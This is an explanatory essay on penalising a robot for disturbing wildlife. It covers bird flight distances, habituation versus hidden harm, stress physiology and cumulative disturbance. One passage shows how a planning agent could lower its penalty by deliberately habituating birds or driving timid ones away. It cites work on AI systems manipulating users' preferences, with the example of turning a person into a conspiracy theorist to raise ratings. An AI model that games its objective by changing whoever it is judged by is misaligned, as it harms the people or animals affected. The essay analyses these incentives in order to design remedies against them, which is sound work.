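If Gill's argument is used carelessly, a long flight distance counts as evidence of harm and a short one as evidence of hidden harm, so no flight distance could show that a disturbance is harmless. Only the animal's survival, breeding or condition can show whether the disturbance is harmful.

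Small studies of breeding often cannot detect harm. Beale reviewed 44 comparisons of nesting success between disturbed and less disturbed birds, and calculated how large a fall each could have missed. In 41 of them, a fall of 10% could have gone undetected. One study that reported no change would have reliably detected only a fall of about 85% or more. Much smaller changes can matter. Beale cites a rise in failed lapwing clutches from 40% to 49%, which researchers blame for the loss of nearly half the lapwings in England and Wales. A designer should therefore be wary of setting a penalty to zero because a small study found no significant effect.

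### A robot that prefers hungry birds

The tidal-flat example shows what happens when a penalty ignores the birds' condition. Suppose the robot now has two equally quick routes, each passing a flock of 50 birds at 60 metres. One flock is well fed, and half of its birds fly when the robot is 100 metres away, as before. The other is hungry, and half of its birds fly only when the robot is 50 metres away. Every bird that flies loses one minute of feeding.

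| Flock | Chance that a bird flies at 60 m | Expected feeding lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well fed | 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 88.1% | 44.0 bird-minutes |
| Hungry | 1 / (1 + e^(0.5)) = 37.8% | 18.9 bird-minutes |

The robot passes the hungry flock for any penalty weight λ above zero. If λ is 0.3, the difference of 25.2 bird-minutes is equivalent to about 7.5 minutes of travel, so the robot would take a route up to about 7.5 minutes longer to pass the birds least able to cope with disturbance.

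The robot prefers to disturb the hungry flock only because the designer measured each flock's response correctly and then assumed that a lost minute matters equally to both. More accurate measurements of flight would not fix this. If the designer had used one average curve for both flocks, the penalty would have been the same for each, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer the hungry one.

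### Correcting the penalty

The most direct correction is to measure how hard the animals are finding it to get enough food. Stillman and Goss-Custard recommend recording this alongside the response, and it suggests a different unit for the penalty. Suppose the tide leaves ten hours a day for feeding. The hungry birds need nine of them and the well-fed birds need six, so they have 60 and 240 minutes to spare. Dividing the expected loss by the spare time gives

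hungry flock: 18.9 / 60 = 0.31

well-fed flock: 44.0 / 240 = 0.18

The robot now passes the well-fed flock. Any method that counts a hungry bird's lost minute as more than 2.3 times as serious as a well-fed bird's would have the same result.

This unit also fits what biologists know about the birds' survival. According to the British Ornithologists' Union article *Low costs of individual responses to disturbance suggest no significant impact*, disturbance reduces survival only if birds can't compensate by moving elsewhere, feeding for longer or feeding more efficiently. An observer or a camera could record the share of the tide that birds spend feeding, which would give an estimate of their spare time. The redshanks, knots and dunlins that feed for at least 90% of the winter daylight would then get more protection than their short flight distances suggest. For birds with no spare time, the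 formula would divide by zero, so a hard limit on distance would make more sense.

If nobody can tell which birds are hungry, the designer could use the curve of the most timid flock for every flock. The penalty would then be 44.0 bird-minutes for either flock, and the robot would no longer seek out the hungry one. But it would sometimes make long detours around birds that would hardly have noticed it.

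Adding physiology helps less than one might expect. Suppose heart-rate measurements show that each bird that stays suffers a hidden cost equal to c minutes of lost feeding. At 60 metres, about 31.1 of the hungry birds and 6.0 of the well-fed birds stay, so the totals are

hungry flock: 18.9 + 31.1c

well-fed flock: 44.0 + 6.0c

The two are equal when c is 1. The extra term therefore changes the robot's choice only if staying is worse for a bird than flying away and losing a minute of food. That may be true of a bird too hungry to leave, but the designer would have to know the bird's condition to tell. Heart-rate data are more useful for finding species like the kittiwake, which a penalty on flight would leave out, but they are hard to collect. Bateman and Fleming warn that catching an animal to measure its stress can affect the result, and favour remote methods such as a dummy egg that records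 a nesting bird's heartbeat.

A designer could increase the penalty where animals have few alternatives, as Gill's four cases suggest. That would require a map of the suitable habitat within reach, which could mislead if other animals already occupy the best places. In a separate field study, Gill, Norris and Sutherland (2001) tested whether people were keeping black-tailed godwits, another wader, away from feeding grounds they needed. If so, more food should have remained uneaten in the disturbed areas. The researchers found no sign of this, even though the birds appeared to avoid people.

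The robot's operator could make a similar check by sampling the mud for leftover food at the end of winter, both near the route and farther away. But Beale points out that the birds might eat all the food and still lack a quiet place to rest. And if hunting elsewhere has reduced the population, the remaining birds may not need to feed near the robot, and the uneaten food would wrongly suggest that the robot had harmed them.

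## Telling habituation from hidden harm

So far, we have assumed that the birds on the tidal flat react to every crossing as if it were the robot's first. Real birds that met the robot every day would probably change, and after a few weeks they might let it come much closer before flying off. The penalty for passing them would then fall, but whether it should depends on why the birds react less.

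### Habituation, sensitisation and tolerance

*Not just 'super-predators'* (Zenth, Blumstein and colleagues, 2025), an essay on how wildlife reacts to people, draws its definitions of habituation, sensitisation and tolerance from a 2009 paper by the marine biologist Lars Bejder and colleagues on how researchers use and misuse the terms. *Habituation* is a learned decline in an individual's response to a repeated stimulus that brings no consequence, good or bad. *Sensitisation* is a learned increase in an individual's response to a repeated stimulus. For example, wild dolphins avoided tourist swimmers more strongly as the number of attempts to swim with them grew. *Tolerance* is the level of disturbance an animal or group puts up with at a given time, whatever the cause.

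A researcher can measure birds' tolerance in an afternoon by walking towards them. But habituation and sensitisation are changes in an individual's tolerance over time, so measuring them takes repeated visits to the same animals.

A flock can become more tolerant without any bird learning anything. Suppose ten birds flee when a person comes within 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 150, 200 and 300 metres. Their average FID is 100 metres. If the three most timid birds move away, the average for the remaining seven is 50 metres.

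A group can look calmer for other reasons. Bold animals may be the ones that settle in busy places, as Čapkun-Huot, Blumstein and colleagues (2024) report of dunnocks, which are small garden birds, in *Toward a unified framework for studying behavioural tolerance*. Some animals stay because they have too much to lose by leaving. Zenth and colleagues give the example of Adélie penguins, which stay put when people approach because their chicks can't yet keep themselves warm. Loud noise may have deafened the animals, or they may have learned that people bring food. Čapkun-Huot and her colleagues therefore recommend the word "tolerance" unless somebody has properly tested for habituation.

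### The calm dolphins of Shark Bay

About 2,700 bottlenose dolphins live in Shark Bay, Western Australia, where two companies ran boat trips to see them. For *Interpreting short-term behavioural responses to disturbance within a longitudinal perspective* (Bejder, Samuels and colleagues, 2006), researchers drove a small motorboat up to groups of dolphins and stayed within 50 metres for 15 minutes, as the tour operators' licences allowed. Observers on shore tracked each group before, during and after the visit. The researchers analysed 78 visits, 49 where the tour boats worked and 29 at a site about 17 kilometres away where boats rarely went.

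When the boat came, the dolphins bunched together, split up and regrouped more often, and swam more erratically. The researchers combined seven measures of behaviour into one score. On average, the boat changed this score by 1.50 at the quiet site and by 0.65 at the busy one. After the boat left, the score was still shifted in the same direction in 82% of visits at the quiet site, but in 48% at the busy one, which is about what chance would give.

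On this evidence alone, a manager would probably have decided that the dolphins had got used to the tour boats. But biologists had studied the bay's dolphins since 1984 and could recognise individuals by their fins. *Decline in Relative Abundance of Bottlenose Dolphins Exposed to Long-Term Disturbance* (Bejder, Samuels and colleagues, 2006) used their records to compare dolphin numbers in two neighbouring areas over three periods of about four and a half years each. One area had no tour companies in the first period, one in the second and two in the third. The other had none throughout.

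When the second company started, the time that tour boats spent within 50 metres of dolphins rose from 0.82 to 1.81 hours a day. The number of dolphins fell by 14.9% (95% confidence interval 8.2% to 20.8%). In the area without tour boats, the number rose by 8.5%, which was not statistically significant. Bejder and his co-authors concluded that the most sensitive dolphins had probably left before the motorboat experiment began. They wrote that they had narrowly avoided giving wildlife managers incorrect information.

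Departures probably don't explain the whole difference between the sites, though. Suppose the dolphins at both sites once reacted equally, with an average change of 1.50, and one in seven then left the busy site. For the rest to average 0.65, those that left would have to have averaged about 6.6, more than four times the average at the quiet site. This check is rough because the scores describe groups, not single dolphins. More dolphins may have left when the first company started, which the study had little power to detect, or those that stayed may also have habituated.

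The researchers also couldn't rule out differences in deaths or immigration between the two areas, and nobody knows how much the move harmed the dolphins that left. But the mild response at the busy site was not evidence that the boats were harmless.

### Busy and quiet forests

*Effect of human recreation on bird anti-predatory response* (Bötsch, Gugelmann and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in woodland birds. The study compared two Swiss forests, near Basel and Zurich, that had about 20 visitors an hour with one in eastern France that had at most one a day. All three had tall deciduous trees and few shrubs, and the researchers worked in early spring, before the leaves opened, so that birds could see a walker equally well in each forest.

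Researchers measured 644 flight initiation distances (FIDs) for nine common species. All except the marsh tit tended to have shorter FIDs in forests closer to a city, although the size of the difference varied widely. A blackbird's FID rose by about 0.7 metres for each kilometre from the nearest city, and a great tit's by less than 0.1 metres.

The birds in the busy forests may have habituated, or bolder birds may have settled there while shy ones kept to quieter places. Bötsch and colleagues say their data can't show which happened. With only three forests, they also can't completely rule out some other local difference as the cause.

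They recommend measuring flight initiation distance at the site where a manager will use it, as Husby does. A local measurement should best predict how many birds will fly tomorrow. But Bötsch and colleagues warn that the most vulnerable birds may already have left a disturbed site. If so, a manager who relied on the local measurement would base the distance on the birds that needed the least protection.

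### Evidence that separates the explanations

The most direct evidence comes from following the same marked animals over time. According to Zenth and colleagues, when researchers approached individual yellow-bellied marmots over 15 years, the animals let people come closer on average, but some that were timid from the start fled from farther and farther away. A researcher looking only at the average would have concluded that the whole colony was getting used to people.

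Čapkun-Huot and colleagues suggest approaching each animal several times, then again after a break. Suppose a bird flees at 100, 80, 65 and 50 metres, and at 70 metres on the first approach after the break. It has kept 30 metres of the 50-metre decline in flight distance. Their statistical model gives each animal its own starting level and rate of change, so it can be used to identify the animals that are becoming more nervous.

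The break is informative because a habituated response should recover at least partly when the stimulus stops. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* quotes this as a standard criterion, along with another that some effects of habituation can last for days or weeks. They can last even longer in bears. In *Bears habituate to the repeated exposure of a novel stimulus*, researchers flew a drone 15 metres above five captive bears 40 times in four weeks. By the third week, the first flight of the day raised their heart rates by an average of no more than 10 beats per minute. After a 118-day break from flights, the response was still about as small.

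This is unusually good evidence of habituation because the same five bears took part throughout, a fence kept them from leaving, and both their heart rates and their visible reactions declined. However, the bears were already used to people and lawnmowers, and the researchers warn that frequent flights could have long-term effects they didn't measure.

Presenting a different stimulus can show whether an animal has stopped reacting to one thing or to everything. In an experiment described in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, rats learned to switch on a light at the front of a chamber, and their responses declined during the session. When the light moved to the rear, they responded more than they had at the start. Tired muscles or dulled senses would have kept their responses low. The new stimulus has to be different enough, though, because the mathematical model in *Habituation as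 optimal filtering* predicts a smaller recovery the more it resembles the old one. Painting the robot another colour might therefore be a weak test.

The table lists the results we would expect under each explanation. Some of these predictions are inferences, and a real population may have both habituated and lost its most timid animals.

| Explanation | Same marked animals over time | After a rest | With a different stimulus |
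| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | Each responds less | Usually some recovery, but perhaps not for months | Stronger response |
| Timid animals left | Those that stayed don't change | Average rises if the timid ones return | No clear prediction |
| Bold animals settled | No change since they arrived | No change | Probably a weak response |
| Nowhere else to go | Response varies with food and habitat | No change unless conditions change | Probably a weak response |
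| Damaged senses | Each responds less | No recovery if the damage is permanent | Weak if it relies on the same sense |

A rest from disturbance is hard to interpret when the animals aren't marked. If the average response rises afterwards, the birds may have lost their habituation, or the timid ones may have come back. If it stays low, the birds' habituation may be long-lasting, like the bears', or the timid ones may have left permanently.

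Even when animals are marked, an observer who records only their movements can misjudge how disturbed they are. Čapkun-Huot and her co-authors write that among masked lapwings, an Australian wading bird, the individuals that let people come closest had raised heart rates for longer than those that seemed more nervous.

### When tolerance helps the animal

A fall in response can also benefit animals, because they waste less time fleeing from harmless people. Female chipmunks in towns tolerate people well and tend to be in better condition than those in natural habitats. Zenth and colleagues argue that wildlife in places with many visitors may benefit from habituation, and that managers could encourage it by restricting hunting and other bad encounters with people. A national park could then admit visitors while disturbing its animals less.

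Tolerance of people can also make animals easier for poachers to kill and help diseases pass between animals and people. Čapkun-Huot and colleagues think this tolerance is unlikely to spread to predators, but Zenth and colleagues cite a study in which city squirrels let both people and model predators come closer. In simulations based on field data, outdoor recreation harmed golden eagles even though they became more tolerant of it.

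Animals can also lose their tolerance much faster than they gained it. After hunting stopped on one of the Kerguelen Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, wild sheep called mouflon took three years to let people come within 30 metres instead of 80. A few gunshots then reversed the change. This is one researcher's personal observation, but it suggests that a response curve measured on calm animals could become wrong within a day.

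### A robot that gains by wearing birds down

Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.2, and repeated passes change the curve on the tidal flat so that half the birds fly when the robot is 50 metres away instead of 100.

| Closest distance | Total cost before the change | Total cost after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| 120 m | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| 200 m | 10.1 | 10.0 |

The robot switches from the 120-metre route to the 60-metre route. Each bird is now calmer, but the flock loses more feeding time per crossing (18.9 bird-minutes instead of 13.4) because the robot passes much closer.

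If the birds have habituated and suffer no hidden harm, the switch is reasonable, because the detour takes 4 minutes and now saves only 17.4 bird-minutes, worth 3.5 minutes at this weight. But the robot would also switch if the curve had moved because the timid birds had left. The penalty would then fall even further, since there would be fewer birds to count.

An agent that plans ahead could cause this change on purpose. Suppose each pass at 60 metres moves the curve 5 metres closer, until it reaches 50, and passes at 120 metres have no effect. If the agent always takes the short route, its loss over the first ten crossings is 68.6, slightly more than the 66.9 for ten detours. After that, each short crossing adds 3.8 and each detour adds 6.7, so the short route has the lower total by the eleventh crossing. Over 20 crossings, the agent's loss is 106 on the short route and 134 on the detour,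 but the birds lose 532 bird-minutes of feeding instead of 269. An agent that mixed the routes would have a reason to frighten the birds even sooner, because one close pass followed by five detours already gives a slightly lower total than six detours.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of incentive in AI systems that serve people. In its example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the system's reward is Bob's rating at the time, the total reward from converting him becomes positive at the third step.

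They also prove a more general result for a simple world in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. The tidal flat meets this condition if we simplify it to two curves, because the long-run cost per crossing is 6.7 with the first curve and 3.8 with the second.

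An agent that considered only the current crossing would have no reason to try to make the birds calmer. But it would still take the short route once they had become calmer for some other reason, such as a busy season of walkers. Carroll and colleagues also point out that planning over a short period can miss delayed harms. For example, a website designed to maximise today's clicks may show clickbait because its objective leaves out the later loss of trust.

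### What the remedies cost

The designer could fix the curve at its value for birds that have never met the robot. The penalty would then stay the same as the birds grew calmer, and the robot would keep taking the 120-metre route. If the habituation is real and harmless, this wastes about half a minute per crossing in the example, because the 4-minute detour saves feeding worth only 3.5 minutes. If the birds had stopped reacting altogether, it would waste all 4 minutes. A fixed curve would also miss sensitisation, so someone would have to keep checking whether the birds had become more nervous. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with people, in which a system that keeps serving someone's original preferences can hold them to views they have good reason to abandon.

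Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a more general version of this remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily harm it. The agent's score uses the value the delicate part would have had under some default action. If the default is to stay ashore, each route's score depends on the curve of a flock the robot never disturbed.

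This removes the agent's reason to wear the birds down, but it may still do so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the delicate part must also be robust to unintended effects, which timid birds may not be. Nobody can observe the same flock with and without the robot, so the designer would also need a model or a similar flock elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which the agent must leave the course of people's preferences exactly as it would otherwise have been. In most of their examples, only doing nothing satisfied this rule.

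Another remedy is to penalize exposure instead of response. The robot might receive a 5-minute penalty for every pass within 100 metres of the feeding area, whether or not any birds fly. This would outweigh the 4-minute detour however calm the birds became, and it would also cover birds that stay put while their heart rates rise. If the habituation is harmless, this approach is as wasteful as a fixed curve. It could also discourage the regular, harmless visits that help animals habituate. The designer would still need more than exposure data to justify the 5-minute figure.

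If an exposure penalty counted only time spent near birds, the robot could reduce it by driving them away. In Shark Bay, when two companies were operating, tour boats spent about 9.6 hours a day in the tourism area but only 1.81 hours within 50 metres of dolphins. If the dolphins left, a penalty based on time near them might fall, but one based on total time in the area would not.

The designer could instead stop the crossings for a while and retest the birds. If their response recovered, the penalty would go back up. But the bears' response hadn't recovered after 118 days, and a break that long would cancel 118 crossings at one a day. If the birds had habituated harmlessly, a break long enough to restore their fear would also undo that useful change, and they could lose up to 44 bird-minutes to the next close pass instead of 18.9. A retest may also give a planning agent the wrong incentive.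 If the result sets the curve for the next season, the agent gains most from lasting changes, such as driving the timid birds away for good.

The curve for unexposed birds should probably stay in place until there is good evidence that it is too cautious. For that, individual marked birds would have to respond less, while the flock's numbers and condition held up as well as those of birds on a flat the robot never crossed. Somebody other than the agent could then lower the curve. An agent that foresaw this could still gain by habituating the birds, but not by driving them away. Collecting the evidence could take a long time, since the Shark Bay researchers needed nearly 15 years of records to show that dolphins had gone missing.

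## Adding up repeated disturbance

The robot on the tidal flat receives a separate penalty for each crossing, and its total penalty for the winter is the sum. But one bird that loses a minute of feeding 40 times in a day may be much worse off than 40 birds that lose a minute each, though both cases add up to 40 bird-minutes. *Cumulative stress* is the combined burden of repeated or different disturbances over time, and adding up single events can underestimate or overestimate it.

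Adding up the area disturbed can understate the damage. In *Predicting the impacts of disturbance on shorebird mortality using a behaviour-based model*, West, Goss-Custard and colleagues (2002) simulated oystercatchers wintering on the Exe estuary in south-west England. For the same total area disturbed, many small disturbances did more damage than a few large ones. A penalty on disturbed area would be the same in both cases.

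A sum is too high when it counts the same animal twice. *Using individual-based bioenergetic models to predict the aggregate effects of disturbance*, which simulates beaked whales near naval sonar, avoids this by counting whales still disturbed by an earlier event towards the next event's total. Suppose there are ten whales and each event stops 60% of them from feeding. If two are still disturbed when a new event begins, the model picks four more for a total of six, whereas adding the events separately would give eight.

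### Why one hormone reading is ambiguous

The usual candidates for a single measure of an animal's whole burden are glucocorticoids, the hormones (mainly cortisol and corticosterone) that help it respond to stress. *Population Consequences of Physiological Responses to Stressors* (New, Reed and colleagues, 2026) explains that the stress response diverts energy from growth and breeding to coping with the stressor. This is often useful for a short time but can be damaging if it continues. Researchers can extract the hormones from blood, droppings, hair or a whale's breath. Baleen, the fringed plates through which some whales filter food, grows continuously, so samples along one bowhead whale's plate can give a hormone record of up to 20 years.

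Long-term stress can either raise or lower an animal's normal glucocorticoid level. *Beyond Glucocorticoids* reports that both changes can accompany poor health, and that levels also rise during exercise. It cites a review by Dickens and Romero, who found no general hormone profile for wild animals under chronic stress. A low reading could come from an animal that is at ease or from one whose hormone system has changed after months of strain.

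Female gray whales had higher glucocorticoid levels than males on average, but their levels tended to be less clearly related to boats and noise. This pattern has several possible explanations. *Body size, nutritional state and endocrine state are associated with calving probability* suggests that females may already be under more stress and so have less capacity to respond. They may also have higher normal levels, or become less sensitive to stress while breeding.

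Ecologists have also tested whether wild animals with higher glucocorticoid levels survive and breed less well, but according to *Measures of physiological stress*, the expected relationship did not appear. A penalty proportional to glucocorticoid level could therefore fall as an animal's condition got worse, much as a penalty based on flight falls when birds are too hungry to leave.

### Allostatic load and reactive scope

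*Allostasis* means keeping the body stable by changing how it works, for example by raising the heart rate in an emergency. *Allostatic load* is the burden this puts on the animal, including the wear and tear from normal stress responses. In 2009 the biologist Michael Romero and his colleagues extended the idea in the *reactive scope model*, in which an animal's capacity to cope shrinks while it is coping.

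The model divides the level of a stress hormone, or of another measure such as heart rate, into four ranges. Levels in the lowest range are too low to sustain life. The second range covers ordinary daily and seasonal changes, and the third is a reserve for emergencies. In the highest range, called overload, the response itself does damage.

The original model was a set of diagrams. Wright, Buch and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical representation of the reactive scope model*, turned it into equations with three boundaries. P is the top of the ordinary range, R is the level at which overload begins, and M is the highest value to which R can recover. In the simplest version, all changes happen at the same rate r:

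- while the level is above P, R falls by r per hour
- while the level is above R, M also falls by r per hour, permanently
- while the level is below P, R rises by r per hour until it reaches M

Suppose, with made-up values, that P = 4, R = M = 10 and r = 1, and that a disturbance holds the hormone at 7. If the disturbance lasts two hours, R falls to 8 and then recovers fully in two hours. If it lasts five hours, R reaches 7 after three hours, and the animal spends the last two in overload. M falls to 8, so R can never again rise above 8. The next time the hormone reaches 7, overload begins after one hour instead of three.

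The same total amount of disturbance can do different damage depending on the rest between disturbances. Two disturbances of two hours each do no lasting damage if they are at least two hours apart. If they are half an hour apart, R has recovered only to 8.5 when the second one starts, and the animal spends the last half hour of it in overload. Wright and colleagues also show that a short, severe response may cause no overload while a mild, long one does, because R falls at the same rate however far the hormone is above P.

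Nobody has yet measured the rates for a wild animal. Wright and colleagues reproduced hormone levels from an experiment on house sparrows, but they chose several of the values by eye and don't claim that the match validates the model. They propose a test in which researchers stress the same animal at least three times, strongly enough to cause overload. Each consecutive pair of events gives an estimate of r, and the estimates should agree. *Varying intensities of chronic stress induce inconsistent responses* reports another experiment on house sparrows, which tested whether more wear and tear would bring on symptoms sooner. The responses were inconsistent. The model is a good reason to doubt plain sums, but a designer can't yet take numbers from it.

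### From a disturbed whale to a smaller population

Marine biologists approach the problem from the other end, by asking how much repeated disturbance a population can stand. US and EU law requires most assessments of risks to marine mammals to consider the consequences of disturbance, according to *Emerging themes in Population Consequences of Disturbance models*. The framework in that title, usually shortened to PCoD, is a chain:

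exposure → response → health → survival and breeding → population

Each arrow stands for a formula that researchers have to estimate. New and colleagues describe the first complete example, which used body fat as the measure of health in southern elephant seals. Disturbance at sea changes how much fat a mother stores, her fat affects her pup's weight at weaning, and that weight affects whether the pup survives.

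*Energetic benefits of resting behaviour in humpback whale mother–calf pairs*, a recent study, covers an early part of the chain, from disturbance to lost blubber. It simulates a 13-metre mother and her calf off Hawaii, who spend 40% of an undisturbed day in resting dives. Daytime disturbance raises the pair's energy use by 64.1 megajoules a day, or 3.9%, and the mother burns another 2.5 kilograms of blubber. She is fasting, so she can't replace it until she returns to her feeding grounds. Thirty such days would use about 75 kilograms, if the daily loss stayed the same. A penalty meant to track harm would also need an estimate of how much blubber a mother can lose before her calf suffers, which the study's figures don't provide.

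The same loss can also matter more at some times than at others. Hin, Harwood and de Roos (2019) modelled pilot whales in *Bio‐energetic modeling of medium‐sized cetaceans shows high sensitivity to disturbance* and found them most sensitive to disturbance in seasons when food was scarce.

### Simulating each bird

Researchers have built computer models of every step by which disturbance affects shorebird survival. *Predicting the effect of disturbance on coastal birds* (Stillman, West and colleagues, 2007) reviews these *individual-based models*, which simulate each animal separately.

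*Solent Disturbance and Mitigation Project Phase II* (Stillman, West and colleagues, 2012) gives a detailed example from a busy stretch of England's south coast. Its model of Southampton Water ran from September to March in one-hour steps. In each step, every bird moved to the patch of mud where it could gain energy fastest, or roosted if the tide had covered the mud. Visitors shut birds out of part of the mud, reduced their feeding time and made them spend energy on flying. Birds could make up for this by feeding for longer or moving elsewhere. A bird that still got too little energy used its reserves, and died if its weight fell to the level at which real birds starve.

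All the simulated waders survived the winter when there were no visitors, but current numbers of visitors reduced survival among dunlins, ringed plovers, oystercatchers and curlews. Survival fell where there were more than about 30 visitors a day per hectare of mud. Oystercatchers suffered partly because disturbance crowded them together, and they fight over their large prey. But disturbance hardly changed the average weight of the birds alive at the end of winter, because the thinnest had already died. Anyone who checked a robot's effects by weighing the surviving birds could miss the harm.

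The result depends a lot on how far the birds can move. When Stillman and colleagues let them go anywhere in Southampton Water, all of them survived despite the visitors. When they were confined to six small areas, survival in the four vulnerable species was about 10% lower than expected. The researchers chose a version with three areas, which fitted observed movements and came closest to survival rates from elsewhere. Their model of nearby Chichester Harbour predicted that every curlew and godwit would starve even without visitors. The food survey had probably missed something, so they didn't use that model to predict the effects of disturbance.

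Work on other estuaries found less cause for concern. In *Disturbance does not have a significant impact on waders in an estuary*, Goss-Custard, Hoppe and colleagues observed people and birds on the Exe over nine winters. The average wader spent less than 0.1% of its daylight feeding time flying away from people, partly because most people used the sand while most birds fed on the mud. Judging by models of Southampton Water and Poole Harbour, daily visits would have to be 29 or 43 times as frequent to reduce the birds' survival.

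### When disturbance combines with other pressures

Animals also have to cope with cold weather, shrinking habitat and poor food supplies. According to *Navigating the unknown*, a review of threats to beaked whales, the effects of several stressors are unlikely to simply add up, because one can amplify or offset another.

Each case can arise with feeding birds. Suppose a bird has 60 minutes to spare each day. Robots take up 30 minutes, and a cold spell makes it feed for 40 minutes longer. It can cope with either, but the two together leave it 10 minutes short, so each makes the other worse. For a bird with no spare time, the two add up, leaving it 70 minutes short. If walkers have already driven the birds off the flat, a robot that arrives soon afterwards frightens none, so the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the two separate losses.

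*Impact of human disturbance on coastal birds* (Collop, 2016) found something similar to the amplifying case in simulations of Poole Harbour. Current levels of human activity weren't reducing the number of birds the harbour could support, but more frequent disturbance became a problem when rising seas removed feeding grounds or overfishing reduced the birds' prey. A penalty calibrated in a good year could therefore be much too low in a bad one, even if the robot and the birds' flight distances stayed the same.

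### Three ways to total a penalty

The simplest penalty is λ × total minutes lost. It suits losses that the animal can't make up, such as the fasting humpback's blubber. It also requires no record of earlier passes, because they don't affect the penalty for a new one. For the same reason, it can't discourage the fiftieth pass of the day more than the first.

A designer could instead charge only for losses above a threshold:

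charge = λ × max(0, total loss − limit)

Goss-Custard, Triplet and colleagues (2006), in *Critical thresholds of disturbance by people and raptors in foraging wading birds*, estimated how often oystercatchers in the Baie de Somme in northern France could be put to flight before their chances of survival fell. The limit was 1.0 to 1.5 times an hour in mild winters with plenty of cockles, and 0.2 to 0.5 times an hour in severe winters with few cockles. People and birds of prey actually put them to flight up to 1.73 times per hour of daylight. On the Exe, West and colleagues found that preventing disturbance in late winter removed nearly all its predicted effect on the population, so a limit could also change with the month.

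The later Exe study argues that reducing disturbance that is already well below the threshold achieves nothing, because that disturbance wasn't affecting the population. This follows if only survival and breeding matter. Someone who also cares about a bird's fear would keep a small penalty for each time the robot makes a bird take flight. The penalty would also discourage the robot from settling just below the threshold, which is only an estimate.

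The third option is a burden that builds up with each exposure and fades between them:

L(next) = ρ × L + new exposure

L is the burden, and ρ is the share of it that remains after each time step. If the time step is one hour and ρ is 0.5, one unit of exposure every hour gives burdens of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With one unit every four hours, the burden falls to a sixteenth of its value between exposures and peaks at about 1.07.

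The designer still has to choose how to penalize the burden. The table compares three ways of spacing eight units of exposure, with a penalty each hour on the amount by which L exceeds 1.5.

| Timing of eight exposures | Plain sum | Highest burden | Burden added over all hours | Excess above 1.5, added over all hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All in the same hour | 8 | 8.0 | 16 | 9.5 |
| One every hour | 8 | 2.0 | 16 | 2.5 |
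| One every three hours | 8 | 1.1 | 16 | 0 |

If the charge were proportional to the burden, spacing out the exposures would not change the total charge, because each exposure adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 in all, whenever it happens. The decay affects the robot's choices only if the charge rises faster than the burden, as it does with a threshold.

If ρ is 0.9 an hour, hourly exposures build up to a burden of 10 instead of 2. A heart rate that settles within minutes would suggest a low ρ, while lost body fat would suggest a higher one because it may take days to replace. For the fasting humpback, ρ is 1 and the burden is a plain sum. A decaying burden assumes that the animal eventually recovers completely, whereas in the reactive scope model overload does permanent damage. To account for that damage, a designer could permanently lower the limit each time the burden exceeded it, but would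 have to guess by how much.

### Ten robots on one flat

Suppose that a robot crosses the tidal flat eight times a day and the birds have 960 minutes in which to feed, as waders on the Wash do on the largest tides. As before, a bird that flies loses one minute, and the chance that it flies is 88.1% when the robot passes at 60 metres and 26.9% at 120 metres. Assume also that the birds' response doesn't change during the day. The expected loss for each bird is:

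| Closest distance | One robot (8 passes) | Ten robots (80 passes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | 7.0 minutes (0.7%) | 70.5 minutes (7.3%) |
| 120 m | 2.2 minutes (0.2%) | 21.5 minutes (2.2%) |

Suppose the limit is 5%, or 48 minutes. Collop and colleagues thought most waders on the Wash could probably cope with losing at least that much. One robot on the short route uses about a seventh of the limit and looks harmless. Six robots take 42 minutes from each bird, and a seventh brings the total to 49, which is over the limit. If each robot's software compares only its own 7 minutes with the 48, all ten will appear to be well within the limit.

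A plain sum doesn't solve this. With λ at 0.1, a robot takes the short route whether it is alone or one of ten. A λ above 0.13 would send all ten on the detour, but it would also send a lone robot that way when there was little need.

Judging by the oystercatchers in the Baie de Somme, a 5% limit may be far too high. A loss of 48 minutes means 48 flights, or three an hour over 16 hours, which is twice the highest threshold there for even a good winter. One robot causes about 0.44 flights an hour, already within the range of thresholds for a poor winter. The comparison is rough, because the French model includes energy use and competition as well as lost time, and a flight there may take more than one minute of a bird's time. But it is a reason to test the limit against survival before relying on it.

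Sending the robots together could help more than a detour. On the Exe, the researchers counted people who stayed together as one visit because they disturbed the birds as a group. If ten robots cross as a convoy eight times a day, each bird takes off at most eight times. At one minute per flight, it loses no more than 8 minutes, or 0.8%, on any route. A convoy might keep birds away for longer, though, so the operator would have to measure how long they took to resume feeding.

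### Who should pay, and what the robots need to know

On the short route, the ten robots exceed the limit by 22.5 minutes per bird, or 1,123 bird-minutes for the flock of 50. How the penalty for this excess is divided among the robots affects whether any of them changes its route. A robot that switches all eight passes to the detour travels for 32 more minutes and saves the flock 245 bird-minutes. The table shows how high λ must be for one robot to switch while the other nine stay on the short route.

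| What each robot pays for | Charge per robot before switching | λ needed to switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An equal share of the excess | 112 bird-minutes | 1.31 |
| A share in proportion to the disturbance it causes | 112 bird-minutes | 0.38 |
| The whole amount by which its own passes raise the excess | 352 bird-minutes | 0.13 |

With equal shares, a robot that takes the detour bears the whole burden and gets a tenth of the benefit, so the weight has to be ten times as high as when each robot is charged for its full effect. Charging for the full effect collects about three times the actual excess. The overcharge doesn't matter if it is only a number in the robots' software, but it might seem unfair to ten companies paying real money.

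Penalizing only the robots that arrive last works badly. The first six robots would face no penalty and would keep to the short route. Even if the other four all took the detour, the birds would lose 50.9 minutes, which is still over the limit.

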